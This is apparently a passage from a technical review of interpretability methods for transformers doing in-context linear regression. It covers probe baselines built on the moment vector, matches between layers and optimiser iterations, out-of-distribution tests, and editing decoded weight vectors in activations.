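When a prompt has fewer examples (n) than dimensions (d), the least-squares weights differ from the true weights, and the moment vector predicts the least-squares weights with an R² of d/(n + d + 1). For d = 20, this baseline falls from 0.91 at n = 1 to 0.49 at n = 20, then rises as n increases further. Prompts with about as many examples as dimensions are therefore best for separating the least-squares weights from the moment vector.

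### Getting past the moment vector

The simplest remedy is to report how much of the variance left unexplained by the baseline the probe explains. If the baseline's R² is B, this share is (R² − B)/(1 − B). With 40 examples, an R² of 0.95 is a much stronger result for d = 20, where B is 0.66 and the share is 0.85, than for d = 4, where B is 0.89 and the share is 0.55. A network probe can rescale X^T y differently for each prompt, so it needs its own baseline, which comes from fitting the same network with X^T y as its only input.

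A stricter test is whether the activation predicts the part of w that X^T y does not. The residual after predicting w from X^T y is w − X^T y/(n + d + 1). On the small dataset, with n = 2 and d = 2, it is (2, −1) − (0.6, 0.2) = (1.4, −1.2). This residual is a flawed target for the probe because it still contains X^T y, so an activation that stores w perfectly but not X^T y cannot predict it well. With d = 4 and n = 40, a linear probe on such an activation would have an R² of only 0.11.

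Giving the probe X^T y along with the activation avoids this problem, because the probe can then subtract the moment vector. An activation that stores w scores 1 on the residual, and one that stores only X^T y still scores 0.

Changing the inputs can make the baseline itself less of a problem. Suppose half of the directions have a larger variance than the other half. If the high-variance directions are the same in every prompt, a linear probe can learn to correct for them. If they change from prompt to prompt, it can't. For 40 noise-free examples, the moment vector alone gives these values of R² for w:

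| Variances in the two halves | High-variance directions | d = 4 | d = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | none | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| 4 and 1 | same in every prompt | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 4 and 1 | new in every prompt | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 100 and 1 | same in every prompt | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| 100 and 1 | new in every prompt | 0.47 | 0.40 |

As the number of examples grows, the baseline approaches 1 for fixed directions. For changing directions, it levels off at 0.74 when the variances are 4 and 1, and at 0.51 when they are 100 and 1. The transformer has to predict well on these prompts, which normally requires training it on them, as Fu and colleagues did.

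The researcher can also fit the probe on one input distribution and test it on another. Suppose a probe fitted on inputs with variance 1 relies entirely on the moment vector. Making every test input 1.41 times as large doubles the variance and, apart from sampling variation, the moment vector for a given w. The probe's predictions also double, and its R² falls from n/(n + d + 1) to exactly 0 for any n and d. A probe that reads w itself would keep its score, because the inputs' scale does not change w.

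Passing this test is strong evidence that the probe is not reading a moment vector in place of w, but a failure is harder to interpret. The transformer may handle the larger inputs badly, or it may store w at a different scale for them. The researcher should first check that the transformer's predictions are still accurate, then refit the probe on the new prompts to see whether w is readable there.

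Label noise provides another comparison because it separates the true, least-squares and ridge weights. Suppose an activation holds one of the vectors below and nothing else. With d = 20 and 40 examples, a linear probe for the true weights would have roughly these scores:

| Vector in the activation | No noise | σ = 1 | σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moment vector | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Least-squares weights | 1 | 0.95 | 0.43 |
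| Ridge weights with the optimal penalty | 1 | 0.95 | 0.54 |

With strong noise, the moment vector predicts the true weights better than least squares does. No function of the prompt can predict them better on average than the ridge weights do, so a score clearly above 0.54 in the last column would point to a leak between the fitting and test prompts.

Probing for all three weight vectors is more informative than probing for the true weights alone. At σ = 5, an activation that holds the ridge weights gives an R² of 1 for them but only 0.81 for the least-squares weights. But at this noise level the moment vector X^T y also predicts the ridge weights with an R² of about 0.87, because a large penalty makes the inverse of S + λI nearly a multiple of the identity. Noise makes ridge easier to distinguish from least squares but harder to distinguish from X^T y, so neither noisy nor noise-free prompts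 are enough alone.

### Should a probe be simple or strong?

Most of these controls try to limit how much the probe's own computation counts towards its score. Hewitt and Liang favour a probe that can compute little on its own. Their best argument is that if a network's activations preserve the input, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough data can learn any task from them. Its accuracy then depends mainly on the task and the probe, and reveals little about the network. They allow for exceptions. On predicting grammatical links between words, a neural network probe reached 92.3% and a simpler bilinear one 89.0%, which suggests that the simpler probe missed some information.

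Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for using the strongest probe available. They define the goal of probing as estimating mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the target. Any probe gives a lower bound on this amount, and a better probe gives a tighter one, so deliberately weakening the probe can only make the estimate worse. On this view, a probe that finds the information is no different from one that learns the task, and researchers can easily mistake a weak probe's failure for missing information.

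They also object to the control task itself. A lookup table that has no learned parameters and simply returns each word's tag from the fitting data solves it as well as anything can. Choosing probes by selectivity therefore favours probes that memorise badly, and they see no reason to penalise memorisation when knowing a language partly consists of having memorised words.

But their argument also implies, as they prove, that if a network maps different sentences to different activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences do. We would then learn something about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the network.

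The consequence is worse for regression because the target is an exact function of the prompt. An ideal probe would recover X^T y and the least-squares weights with an R² of 1 from the raw input, from an untrained network that preserves the prompt, and from every layer of a trained one. Mutual information therefore can't distinguish a transformer that solves the regression from one that only stores the prompt. Researchers want to know whether the transformer has put the answer into a form that its later layers can use. That favours simple probes, and Pimentel and colleagues concede that ease of extraction is worth studying, though they consider it hard to define.

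Their other proposal transfers well to in-context regression. They define the gain as the information in an activation minus the information in a simpler function of it, and prove that this equals the information the activation adds once the simpler function is known. For the language model BERT, the simpler function was a fixed vector for each word that ignores the context. BERT's activations predicted parts of speech better than these vectors in only five of eleven languages, and the largest gain on grammatical relations was about 12%. The equivalent for regression is to compare a probe on the activation and X^T y together with a probe on X^T y alone, using R² in place of mutual information.

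The choice of probe should depend on the claim. A linear probe gives more convincing evidence that a transformer has computed w, since the probe can't multiply inputs by labels itself. To argue that an activation does not contain w, the researcher should use the strongest probe that the data can support, because a linear probe would miss a copy that is encoded nonlinearly.

Belinkov's review, *Probing Classifiers*, uses the name "Pareto probing" for the compromise mentioned earlier, reporting a probe's accuracy together with its complexity. Recent studies still use different types of probe, but with more specific baselines, such as a short input history or labels shuffled within positions. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still covers control tasks and probe complexity in separate sections, followed by one on causal methods, which test whether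 the network uses the information a probe finds.

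## Comparing candidate algorithms layer by layer

A decoded weight vector could come from any regression algorithm that reaches the same answer. To narrow down the algorithm, researchers compare a transformer's predictions with those of known methods, either at the output or after each layer. They also look for quantities specific to one method and test the model on prompts unlike those it was trained on. Each comparison can rule out some algorithms, but no published comparison has yet narrowed them to one.

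### Weights induced from behaviour

The induced weight vector makes it possible to compare a model that outputs only labels with an algorithm that outputs weights. Fu and colleagues compute it by fitting weights to the model's predictions on many more than d queries per prompt. If the queries are the rows of a matrix Q and the predictions form a vector p, the least-squares fit is (Q^T Q)^-1 Q^T p.

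Every model has an induced weight vector, even one whose predictions are not linear in the query. Suppose a model receives the small dataset and outputs 2 for the query (1, 0), −1 for (0, 1) and 1.3 for (1, 1). No weight vector fits all three outputs, because a linear predictor that gives 2 and −1 for the first two queries must give 1 for the third. The fit still returns (2.1, −0.9), which misses each output by 0.1. Researchers should therefore report the size of the misfit along with the induced weights.

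An induced weight vector describes the network's outputs for one prompt and is not tied to a layer, whereas a decoded weight vector is read from a particular activation by a probe fitted on many prompts. Either can exist without the other. For example, a network that runs gradient descent by updating its labels has only the induced vector.

Prompts with noisy labels or fewer examples than dimensions are useful for comparing the weight vector decoded from a model's activations with the weights induced from its predictions, because the textbook estimates differ on these prompts. If the model predicts from the decoded vector, that vector should be closer to the induced weights than to any textbook estimate that the model's outputs don't match.

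Akyürek and colleagues made the first detailed comparisons in 2022, mostly for d = 8. They measured the average squared difference between the model's predictions and each algorithm's, and the distance between their induced weights. On noise-free data, their model was closer to least squares than to nearest-neighbour averaging or a single step of gradient descent. The shallowest models behaved most like one gradient step, deeper ones like ridge regression, and still deeper ones like least squares. Ridge regression also matched best when the labels were noisy. With fewer than eight examples, the predictions were not fully linear in the query, so the induced weights are only approximate.

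These matches all concern the final prediction, where several algorithms agree. The change with depth is more suggestive, but it comes from comparing separately trained models, and a shallow model may not work like the first few layers of a deep one.

### Matching layers to iterations

Fu and colleagues made the comparison within a single 12-layer transformer, which they trained on noise-free problems with d = 20 and up to 40 examples. To get a prediction from each layer, they retrained the output layer on that layer's activations and kept all other parameters frozen. Each retrained output layer is a linear probe at the query position, trained to predict the next label.

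They then ran each candidate algorithm for different numbers of steps and looked for the number that best matched each layer. Their main measure is the cosine similarity between two predictors' lists of errors after 1, 2, 3 and more examples, which is 1 if the lists are proportional. The table gives the approximate number of steps with the highest similarity, with that similarity in brackets. Conjugate gradient is a faster method related to gradient descent that computes its step sizes and directions separately for each prompt.

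| Layer | Newton updates | Gradient descent steps | Conjugate gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 (0.929) | 1 (0.870) | 1 (0.937) |
| 4 | 5 (0.923) | 50 (0.831) | 2 (0.923) |
| 5 | 8 (0.927) | 50 (0.905) | 4 (0.930) |
| 6 | 10 (0.954) | 50 (0.946) | 7 (0.957) |
| 7 | 14 (0.980) | 250 (0.974) | 12 (0.982) |
| 8 | 16 (0.988) | 400 (0.982) | 24 (0.990) |
| 9 | 20 (0.993) | 900 (0.986) | 37 (0.994) |

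From layer 3 to layer 9, the best match rises from 2 to 20 Newton updates, or about three per layer. The best-matching number of gradient descent steps grows roughly exponentially, though these counts are coarse because the comparison covers only one step and multiples of 50. The last three layers all match 20 or 21 Newton updates, because by then both the model and Newton's method have nearly reached the least-squares solution.

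Gradient descent needs hundreds of steps even though all input coordinates have the same variance, probably because some prompts have about as many examples as dimensions. With 20 examples and d = 20, the moment matrix S is close to singular, and its condition number is typically in the thousands.

The number of steps is much better evidence than the similarity, which hardly differs between the algorithms in the later layers. When Fu and colleagues compared induced weights instead of errors, gradient descent matched slightly better than Newton's method from layer 6 onwards, with a similarity of 0.978 against 0.974 at layer 12. Gradient descent looks implausible because a 12-layer model has no obvious way to take 900 plain gradient steps.

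High error similarity can also be nearly meaningless. Layers 1 and 2 have an error similarity of 0.92 with Newton's first step, but their induced-weight similarity with it is about 0. The retrained output layers have apparently learned to predict values close to 0 for every query, so their error is roughly the label with its sign reversed. Newton's errors after one step are still similar to that.

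A model that always outputs 0 would have an error similarity of about 0.5 even with exact least squares. With t noise-free examples, least squares has an expected squared error of 20 − t until t = 20 and no error afterwards, while guessing 0 has an expected squared error of 20 throughout. The two errors also tend to have the same sign when there are few examples. Their cosine similarity over 40 positions is therefore roughly the square root of 190/800, or 0.49. Layer 1 has a similarity of 0.51 with Newton's method after 21 updates, so similarities are informative only above about 0.5. The comparison in late layers also depends almost entirely on prompts with fewer than 20 examples, since neither method makes sizeable errors after that.

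The method can still tell some algorithms apart. Fu and colleagues also trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary. Its average error was close to that of Newton's method after five updates. But its list of errors was more similar to that of online gradient descent, which updates the weights using only the newest example. The LSTM's similarity was 0.954 with online gradient descent and 0.920 with Newton's method, while the transformer's was 0.806 and 0.991, respectively.

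Querying the models on examples that had already appeared in the prompt confirmed the difference. The LSTM did better on recent examples than on early ones, as online gradient descent does, while five Newton updates have the same average error on early and recent examples. A researcher who looked only at the average error could have concluded that the LSTM ran a few steps of Newton's method.

### What a matching rate leaves open

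Fu and colleagues also compared the transformer with BFGS, which builds up an estimate of the inverse of S from successive gradients, and found another linear match from layer 6 to layer 11. They conclude that the transformer approximately implements some second-order method, but not necessarily Newton's method. Second-order methods correct for the curvature of the squared error, which S determines.

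The conjugate gradient results complicate even this weaker claim. Fu and colleagues conclude that the transformer converges faster than conjugate gradient because the number of matching steps roughly doubles from layer to layer. But with exact arithmetic, conjugate gradient finishes in at most 20 steps when d = 20, so the matches at 24 and 37 steps must come from rounding errors or implementation details. At every layer in the table, conjugate gradient matches the transformer at least as closely as Newton's method does.

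The two methods reach similar predictions by very different calculations. Fourteen Newton updates involve powers of S up to S^32767, while 12 conjugate gradient steps need powers only up to S^11, with coefficients chosen for each prompt. Layer 7 matches both with a similarity of about 0.98. The similarity therefore reflects how accurate the layer's predictions are and on which prompts they go wrong, but it is little evidence of which powers of S the transformer has computed.

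The retrained output layer may also account for some of the apparent progress at a layer. If the query position still holds the predictions from several earlier steps, a linear readout can combine them into a better prediction than any single step provides. This cannot fully explain the results, since combining the first few plain gradient steps never produces a higher power of S than those steps contain, but it makes "three updates per layer" less precise than it sounds. The known construction for Newton's method performs only one update per layer, so it can't be an exact description of this model either.

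Vladymyrov and colleagues replied that GD++, the variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at every layer, can converge about as fast as Newton's method. Fu and colleagues accepted this result in a footnote and counted it as support for their own claim, because GD++ implicitly approximates the inverse of S. Both sides are right in a sense, since GD++ multiplies the inputs by a matrix that depends on S, and so the known lower limits on the speed of gradient methods do not apply to it. But calling both methods "second-order" hides the difference between them. Comparing what each method would store at individual positions is more useful.

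### Probing for preconditioned inputs

Any fast method has to correct for inputs that vary more in some directions than in others. Von Oswald and colleagues looked for this correction directly in their 2023 work on dynamical systems, where the model predicts the next state and every sequence has its own hidden transition matrix. Their construction replaces each state x_t with the preconditioned input (S + λI)^-1 x_t, where S is the moment matrix of the earlier states and λ is the ridge penalty, which they write as 1/λ. A single gradient step then gives the ridge prediction.

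The construction approximates z = (S + λI)^-1 x by starting with z = x and repeatedly adding the remaining error, x − (S + λI)z. For example, dividing 1 by 0.5 this way gives 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2. The plain version diverges if S is too large, so a usable version multiplies each correction by a step size. Chebyshev iteration also adds a multiple of the previous change, which speeds up convergence. Each correction only needs the product of S and z, so one layer of linear attention can perform it.

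von Oswald and colleagues fitted a separate linear probe for every layer and context length. The target was the result of six Chebyshev steps, and not the exact preconditioned input. The probes became more accurate in deeper layers and with longer contexts, both in six-layer networks with linear attention and in standard transformers with softmax attention. Probes for the next state improved in the same way, but that would happen in any model whose predictions improve from layer to layer.

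The improvement with context length is weak evidence because a probe can achieve some of it from x_t alone. As the number of earlier inputs n grows, S approaches a multiple of the identity, and the preconditioned input approaches a multiple of x_t. For independent standard Gaussian inputs and no penalty, a linear probe that reads only x_t predicts S^-1 x_t with an R² of

(n − d)(n − d − 3) / ((n − d − 1)(n − 1)),

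provided n is greater than d + 3. With d = 20, this is 0.46 after 40 inputs and 0.79 after 100. The states of a dynamical system are not independent, so the exact values will differ, but the baseline should also rise with context length there.

The improvement with depth is stronger evidence because this baseline is the same for every layer. It suggests that the network transforms its inputs using S, which neither plain gradient descent nor a fixed preconditioner does. But Newton's method would produce the same result, since in the construction by Fu and colleagues each position holds M x_t, which converges to S^-1 x_t. A better test for distinguishing the two accounts would use each method's intermediate approximations as separate targets and check whether they become most decodable in the predicted order.

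von Oswald and colleagues also compared predictions, in a way that leaves less room for a lucky match. They gave the construction as many steps as the transformer had attention layers and tuned its settings to minimise its own prediction error, without fitting them to the transformer. Its error then fell with context length almost exactly as the transformer's did, for both a 3-layer and a 7-layer model. Fu and colleagues, by contrast, picked the number of Newton updates that fitted each layer best.

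Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether a theory of linear attention applies to standard transformers, which use softmax attention. They trained a linear attention layer to reproduce the outputs of one softmax layer and then swapped it in. For large enough inputs, the swap barely changed the loss when the replaced layer was the second or later. It did not work for the first layer, which copies neighbouring states into the same position and needs the softmax to do so precisely.

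For the networks with linear attention, they could also inspect the parameters. Each attention head has 3,200 parameters, but a version with only 16 reproduced the trained network's behaviour almost exactly. Even this compact version was hard to match to a known algorithm, so they turned to probes.

### Reverse regression

Reverse regression predicts the model's output from the terms of a hypothesised formula. If the model computes that formula, the formula's terms should have the expected coefficients, and any unrelated terms added to the regression should have coefficients near zero. Hagiwara applied this method to a two-layer network with masked linear attention, where the mask keeps the query out of the sums over examples. The network solves regression problems with one input variable, an intercept and 50 noisy examples.

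For a query u, the least-squares prediction is

ȳ + (C/V)(u − x̄),

where x̄ and ȳ are the mean input and mean label, V is the variance of the inputs, and C is the covariance of inputs and labels. Multiplied out, this has three terms: ȳ, uC/V and −x̄C/V. Hagiwara regressed the network's output on these three, six other terms and a constant, across 1,000 prompts. The network's output is a weighted sum of its final activations, so the same regression also works for parts of the output. The table shows the results for the full output and its two main parts, which come from the first activation coordinate.

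| Term | Full output | Part from the query position | Part from the example positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ȳ | 1.000 | 0.046 | 0.951 |
| uC/V | 1.000 | 1.003 | −0.003 |
| x̄C/V | −1.003 | −0.243 | −0.758 |
| ȳ/V (not in the formula) | 0.000 | 0.722 | −0.720 |
| R² | 0.99997 | 0.998 | 0.957 |

The coefficients for the full output contain almost no information beyond the network's accuracy, so they are not strong evidence that it computes the formula. Hagiwara trained the network to output the least-squares prediction, and its mean squared error on new prompts was 0.000058. The predictions have a variance of about 2, so the formula must account for all but about 0.003 percent of it. We can therefore calculate the R² of 0.99997 from the error without running the regression.

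Gradient descent would pass the same test. Hagiwara found that four well-tuned gradient steps on the slope had an error of 0.000061, so regressing their predictions on the same terms would also give an R² of about 0.99997, although gradient descent never divides by V. Hagiwara argues that two layers may be too few for four gradient steps, since one step had an error of at least 0.043. That is a reasonable argument against gradient descent, but it is based on the size of the network rather than the regression.

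The separate parts are more informative because accuracy on the task does not determine them. The query position provides nearly all of the dependence on u, while the other positions provide most of the constant part of the prediction. Both parts contain terms that are not in the formula, such as ȳ/V, but that cancel in the sum. The trained network does not follow Hagiwara's construction exactly, because in that construction a single number at the query position provides the entire prediction.

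Hagiwara argues that the difference arises because linear attention can produce the same output from different internal values, and concludes that the network still uses the construction in this looser sense. The evidence for this conclusion is weak. The terms were chosen partly to improve the fit in the last column, and the analysis covers only one of ten training runs. That run was one of the two in which the network's rescaling closely tracked the input variance. The result is best read as an example of what training can produce.

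Prompts with an unusual input variance would distinguish the closed formula from gradient descent. Suppose the step size is tuned so that one step reaches the correct slope when V = 1. When V = 0.25, each step removes only a quarter of the remaining error, so after four steps 0.75^4, or 32 percent, of the slope is still missing, whereas the closed formula would give the full slope. However, a network trained only on inputs with variance near 1 may fail on such prompts for other reasons. This is also the main difficulty with the next kind of evidence.

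### Prompts outside the training distribution

On noise-free data, least squares predicts correctly whenever the example inputs span the query, whatever directions those inputs lie in. In *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) tested whether trained transformers do too. Using d = 20 and 40 examples, they restricted the training inputs to a random 10-dimensional subspace, then tested the transformer on new prompts from this subspace, from the 10 directions orthogonal to it, and from the full space.

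The transformer predicted well in the training subspace and badly in the orthogonal one, while least squares did equally well in both. When Hill and colleagues mixed inputs from the two subspaces, the transformer's error rose gradually as the share from the training subspace fell. The transformer failed in very similar ways when they restricted the training weights instead of the inputs, and when they changed the dimension of the subspace. They conclude that neither least squares nor gradient descent can explain how these transformers generalise.

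Garg and colleagues reported that in-context learners cope with some shifts, which seems to contradict this. Hill and colleagues suggest that the earlier test was easier because the query differed from the examples in the same prompt, whereas their own test prompts differ from everything in training.

The failure is strong evidence against a transformer that runs least squares on arbitrary inputs, but much weaker evidence against one that learned a regression algorithm for its training inputs. If no training input has a component in some direction, the parameters that process this component receive no training signal and keep roughly their initial random values. The transformer could therefore run a good algorithm on the ten directions it was trained on, while these untrained parameters scramble the input from the other ten. Preconditioned gradient descent has the same weakness, because the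 preconditioner does not affect the training loss in a direction with no input variance, so training does not push it toward a useful value there.

Hill and colleagues tested a related explanation, that the transformer ignores the unfamiliar directions. If so, it should behave like least squares on inputs projected onto the training subspace, and it did not. This result rules out a transformer that fully discards the unfamiliar part of each input, but that part could still enter the calculation as noise. This seems more likely, since training does not reward discarding components that never occur.

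When the training weights are restricted, the best possible predictor for them can fail on other weights. Suppose d = 2 and every training weight vector has the form (a, 0). The ideal predictor for this training distribution ignores the second input coordinate, finds a from a single example, and fails completely when the true weights are (0, 1). It still performs regression, but on one coordinate. With d = 20 and weights in a known 10-dimensional subspace, the ideal predictor needs only 10 examples, so it would beat ordinary least squares on prompts with 10 to 19 examples.

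Hill and colleagues also found that, without any shift, the transformer's error was several orders of magnitude higher than that of least squares once there were enough examples to determine the weights. On noise-free data, only rounding limits the accuracy of exact least squares, so an iterative method that stops early can also have a much larger error. The error of their ridge baseline was also much larger than that of least squares. The gap rules out exact least squares but is consistent with an approximate method. Fu and colleagues had already suggested that late layers gain little from extra precision once the error is very small.

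Sometimes a failure points to a particular algorithm. Hill and colleagues trained another transformer on noisy labels and tested it without noise. It did worse than least squares and about as well as ridge regression, as we would expect if training had fixed a ridge penalty in the parameters. The subspace experiments don't point to a particular algorithm, because no candidate correctly predicts the errors on unfamiliar directions.

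The activations also changed on unfamiliar prompts. For each prompt, Hill and colleagues collected the final activations at the input positions and found the directions in which they varied most. The top two directions were almost the same across prompts from the training subspace. They used the spread of these two directions on familiar prompts to draw a region meant to contain 95 percent of such prompts. It contained 94 percent of new prompts from the training subspace and 19 percent of those from the orthogonal subspace. For a transformer trained on the full space, the figures were 91 and 93 percent.

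Finding only two dominant directions is weak evidence about the algorithm, since the final activation needs to provide only one number, the prediction. But checking whether activations stay in those directions helps interpret probe failures. If a probe fails on shifted prompts and the activations have also left their usual directions, the transformer itself has probably stopped working normally, so the failure is weak evidence about what the probe decoded before the shift.

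A shift is most useful when the candidate algorithms predict different errors. For example, doubling every input and computing the labels from the same weights multiplies S by 4 but leaves the least-squares weights unchanged. Newton's estimates also stay the same if the starting guess is scaled to S, as in the version Fu and colleagues use, but gradient descent with a fixed step size can become unstable. On the small dataset with η = 0.3, the first two gradient descent estimates change from (0.9, 0.3) and (1.17, 0.24) to (3.6, 1.2) and (−2.88, −3.36), and later ones move further and further from (2, −1). Finding this growing overshoot across a transformer's layers on doubled inputs would be good evidence for fixed-size gradient steps. A general loss of accuracy would be weaker evidence because it could have many causes.

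## Intervening on the decoded quantity

A probe can show that an activation contains the weight vector (2, −1), but not that the network predicts with it. The decoded weights and the prediction depend on the same examples, so they will agree even if the network makes its prediction some other way. An intervention breaks this link by changing the decoded weights while leaving the prompt alone. Regression suits interventions well because the researcher knows that the network should then predict the dot product of the new weights and the query.

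### Editing the weight vector

The test uses a linear readout ŵ = P a + b, where a is the activation and P is a matrix with d rows.

1. Fit P and b on one set of prompts and check the R² on another.
2. Choose a new weight vector w', for example by drawing it from the training distribution.
3. Compute the smallest change to the activation that moves the readout from ŵ to w'.
4. Add this change and run the remaining layers on several queries.
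5. Compare each prediction with w'·x_query.

Many changes would move the readout to w', because an activation has far more numbers than w. The shortest one is

Δa = P^T (P P^T)^-1 (w' − ŵ).

Multiplying the change by P gives w' − ŵ, as required. Any other solution adds a component that P maps to zero, which makes the change longer.

In the small dataset, the prediction for the query (1, 1) is 2 − 1 = 1. Changing the weights from (2, −1) to (2, 0) should move it to 2. But one query is not enough, because an edit that adds 1 to every prediction or doubles every weight also gives 2:

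| Query | Before the edit | Weights set to (2, 0) | 1 added to every prediction | Weights doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

With more than d queries, the researcher can fit the induced weight vector after the edit and compare it with w'. To summarise many edits, the researcher can regress the change in prediction on (w' − ŵ)·x_query. The slope is 1 if the edits had their full effect and 0 if they had none.

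We found no published edit of a decoded regression weight vector, but researchers have made similar edits in language models. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) used the inverse of a linear map to change the object that a model predicts for a given subject. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applied the formula above to a language model's estimates of a hidden state.

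The closest regression study is Yan, Yang and Zhong's *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026). They trained transformers on a finite set of weight vectors, with d = 6 for regression. For tasks from this set, they describe the activations as mixtures of "task vectors", each based on the average activation for one training task. Editing such a mixture changes which training tasks the model relies on, whereas the test above writes an arbitrary w' through a linear readout.

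### Swapping the whole activation and random directions

It makes sense to replace a whole activation with the one from another prompt before editing only part of it. *Linearity of Relation Decoding* treats this substitution as an upper bound on what its own edit could achieve. In regression, the other prompt can keep the same inputs and use labels computed from w'. For w' = (2, 0), the small dataset's labels change from 2 and 1 to 2 and 2, so the two prompts differ only in y2. If replacing the whole activation at y2 doesn't change the prediction, a smaller edit there probably won't either.

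The researcher should also try random changes of the same length as Δa. If these move the prediction as much, the effect is not specific to the decoded directions. But random directions are an easy control to beat, because activations often vary mostly in a few directions that later layers depend on. A harder control uses the difference between the activations of two prompts with the same weights w but different inputs, scaled to the length of Δa. This change is typical of the network's activations, but it shouldn't affect a prediction that depends only on w and the query.

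### Editing the moment vector

The same method could help to identify the algorithm. Suppose a linear readout finds the moment vector X^T y in an early layer, and the researcher adds (1, 1) to it, changing it from (3, 1) to (4, 2). If the network later multiplies it by S^-1, the weights should change by S^-1·(1, 1) = (0, 1). Other algorithms predict different changes:

| How the network uses X^T y | Change for query (1, 0) | Change for (0, 1) | Change for (1, 1) |
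|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ridge with λ = 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| One gradient step with η = 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The query (1, 1) can't distinguish ridge from the gradient step, but the other two can. This experiment would test the algorithm more directly than comparing errors across layers, because it measures what the network does to a vector it has already computed.

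### Reading a failed edit

An edit can fail because later layers don't use the readout's directions. If swapping the whole activation works but the edit doesn't, this is the likely cause. A nonlinear encoding, like the one in the small network in *Seeing is Believing*, can produce the same pattern, because moving the activation along a straight line could then change the weight by different amounts in different prompts.

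The intervention may also be at the wrong position. The query position could get its information from other labels, or it may already have done so in an earlier layer. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that replacing the activations at every position of a layer has exactly the same effect as replacing the input, if the two prompts have the same length and each layer depends only on the one before. A researcher can therefore start by swapping every position, which must work, and then narrow the swap to fewer positions.

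Redundant copies of w can hide almost all of the effect of editing one. In the 2022 experiment by Akyürek and colleagues, every label position from y4 on may hold a copy of w, which would make 37 copies on a 40-example prompt. If the query position averages them, editing one copy moves the prediction by 1/37 of the intended change, or 0.03 instead of 1 in the running example. Editing all the copies together would reveal the hidden effect.

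Later layers may also correct the edit. Suppose we change the weights to (2, 0) in a network that runs gradient descent with η = 0.3, and two steps remain. The original examples still imply (2, −1), so the next step changes the weights to (1.7, −0.3) and the one after to (1.67, −0.42). The prediction for (1, 1) is then 1.25 instead of the 2 that the edited weights would give. If the same edit has a larger effect in later layers, that would therefore be evidence for an iterative method.

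The remaining explanation is that the network doesn't use the decoded weights. It might predict the label through an implicit gradient step without predicting w, as *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* says most earlier work found. To argue for this, the researcher has to rule out the other explanations, which takes much more work than showing that one edit succeeds.

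### Why the best decoder can give a useless edit

A probe can decode a weight perfectly and still give the wrong direction for editing it. Suppose one entry of an activation, a2, equals the second weight plus a random disturbance e, and another entry, a3, equals −e/10. The weight has variance 1, e has standard deviation 0.1, and later layers use only a2.

On its own, a2 predicts the weight with an R² of 0.99. An unpenalised probe fits a2 + 10·a3, which equals the weight exactly (R² = 1). The smallest edit that raises this readout by 1 adds about 0.01 to a2 and 0.1 to a3. Later layers don't use a3, so the prediction for (1, 1) rises from 1 to 1.01 instead of 2.

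Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, study this problem at UC Berkeley. They split the activations into principal components, uncorrelated directions ordered by variance. A ridge probe gives each direction the weight

weight = covariance / (variance + λ/n),

where the covariance is with the target and n is the number of fitting samples, not the number of examples in a prompt. Without a penalty, a tiny variance can turn a tiny covariance into a large weight.

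In the example, the low-variance direction has variance 0.000099 and covariance 0.00099, so its unpenalised weight is 10. Setting λ/n = 0.01 reduces that weight to about 0.1 and lowers the probe's R² only to 0.99. The smallest edit then adds 1.01 to a2 and moves the prediction to 2.01.

More data would not solve this problem, because 10 is the correct weight for decoding regardless of the number of prompts. With limited data, chance covariances make the problem worse. Emneby and colleagues show that an irrelevant direction typically gets an unpenalised weight of about σ_f/(σ_v √n), where σ_f and σ_v are the standard deviations of the target and the direction, and n is the number of samples. With n = 8,000, σ_f = 1 and σ_v = 0.01, the weight is about 1.1.

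They tested the effect in two networks. One was a four-layer transformer trained on sequences from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unobserved states and emits a visible symbol at each step. The target was the vector of probabilities of the three hidden states. They could use this vector to calculate the correct next-symbol probabilities after any edit. They made the edits with the smallest-change formula above.

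The other was the language model Llama-2-7B, where the target was a person's birth year. They replaced the activation's component along the probe direction with the one from a prompt about another person, and checked whether the predicted decade changed to that person's birth decade. For comparison, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains directions on the outcomes of interventions.

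| Network | Directions from | Decoding error | Intervention error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model | Unpenalised probe | 0.000095 | 0.214 |
| Hidden Markov model | Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.00399 | 0.00195 |
| Hidden Markov model | DAS | 0.00321 | 0.00188 |
| Llama-2-7B | Unpenalised probe | 0.067 | 13.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 |

Emneby and colleagues got an intervention error of 13.7 on Llama-2-7B without any edit. In both networks, the unpenalised probe decoded best, but its edits had almost no effect. In the hidden Markov model, a single direction with a variance of about 10^-18 accounted for 91.5 percent of the unpenalised probe's squared weight.

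The problem showed up in held-out error only on Llama-2-7B, where the unpenalised probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on new prompts. In the hidden Markov model, the unpenalised probe still decoded held-out sequences about ten times as accurately as the ridge probe. A high held-out R² therefore doesn't show that a readout is suitable for editing.

Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by intervention error. Maximising it is not a good rule, because very large penalties made the edits worse again. They chose the penalty and reported the intervention error without a train/test split, which probably makes the ridge probes look slightly better than they are. That can't explain a hundredfold difference in the hidden Markov model, but the remaining error on Llama-2-7B, the only language model they tested, is large.

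Neither test concerns regression weights, but the formula applies to any linear probe with a continuous target. A probe used for editing may therefore need a penalty even with unlimited data, although extra prompts remain the better remedy for poor decoding.

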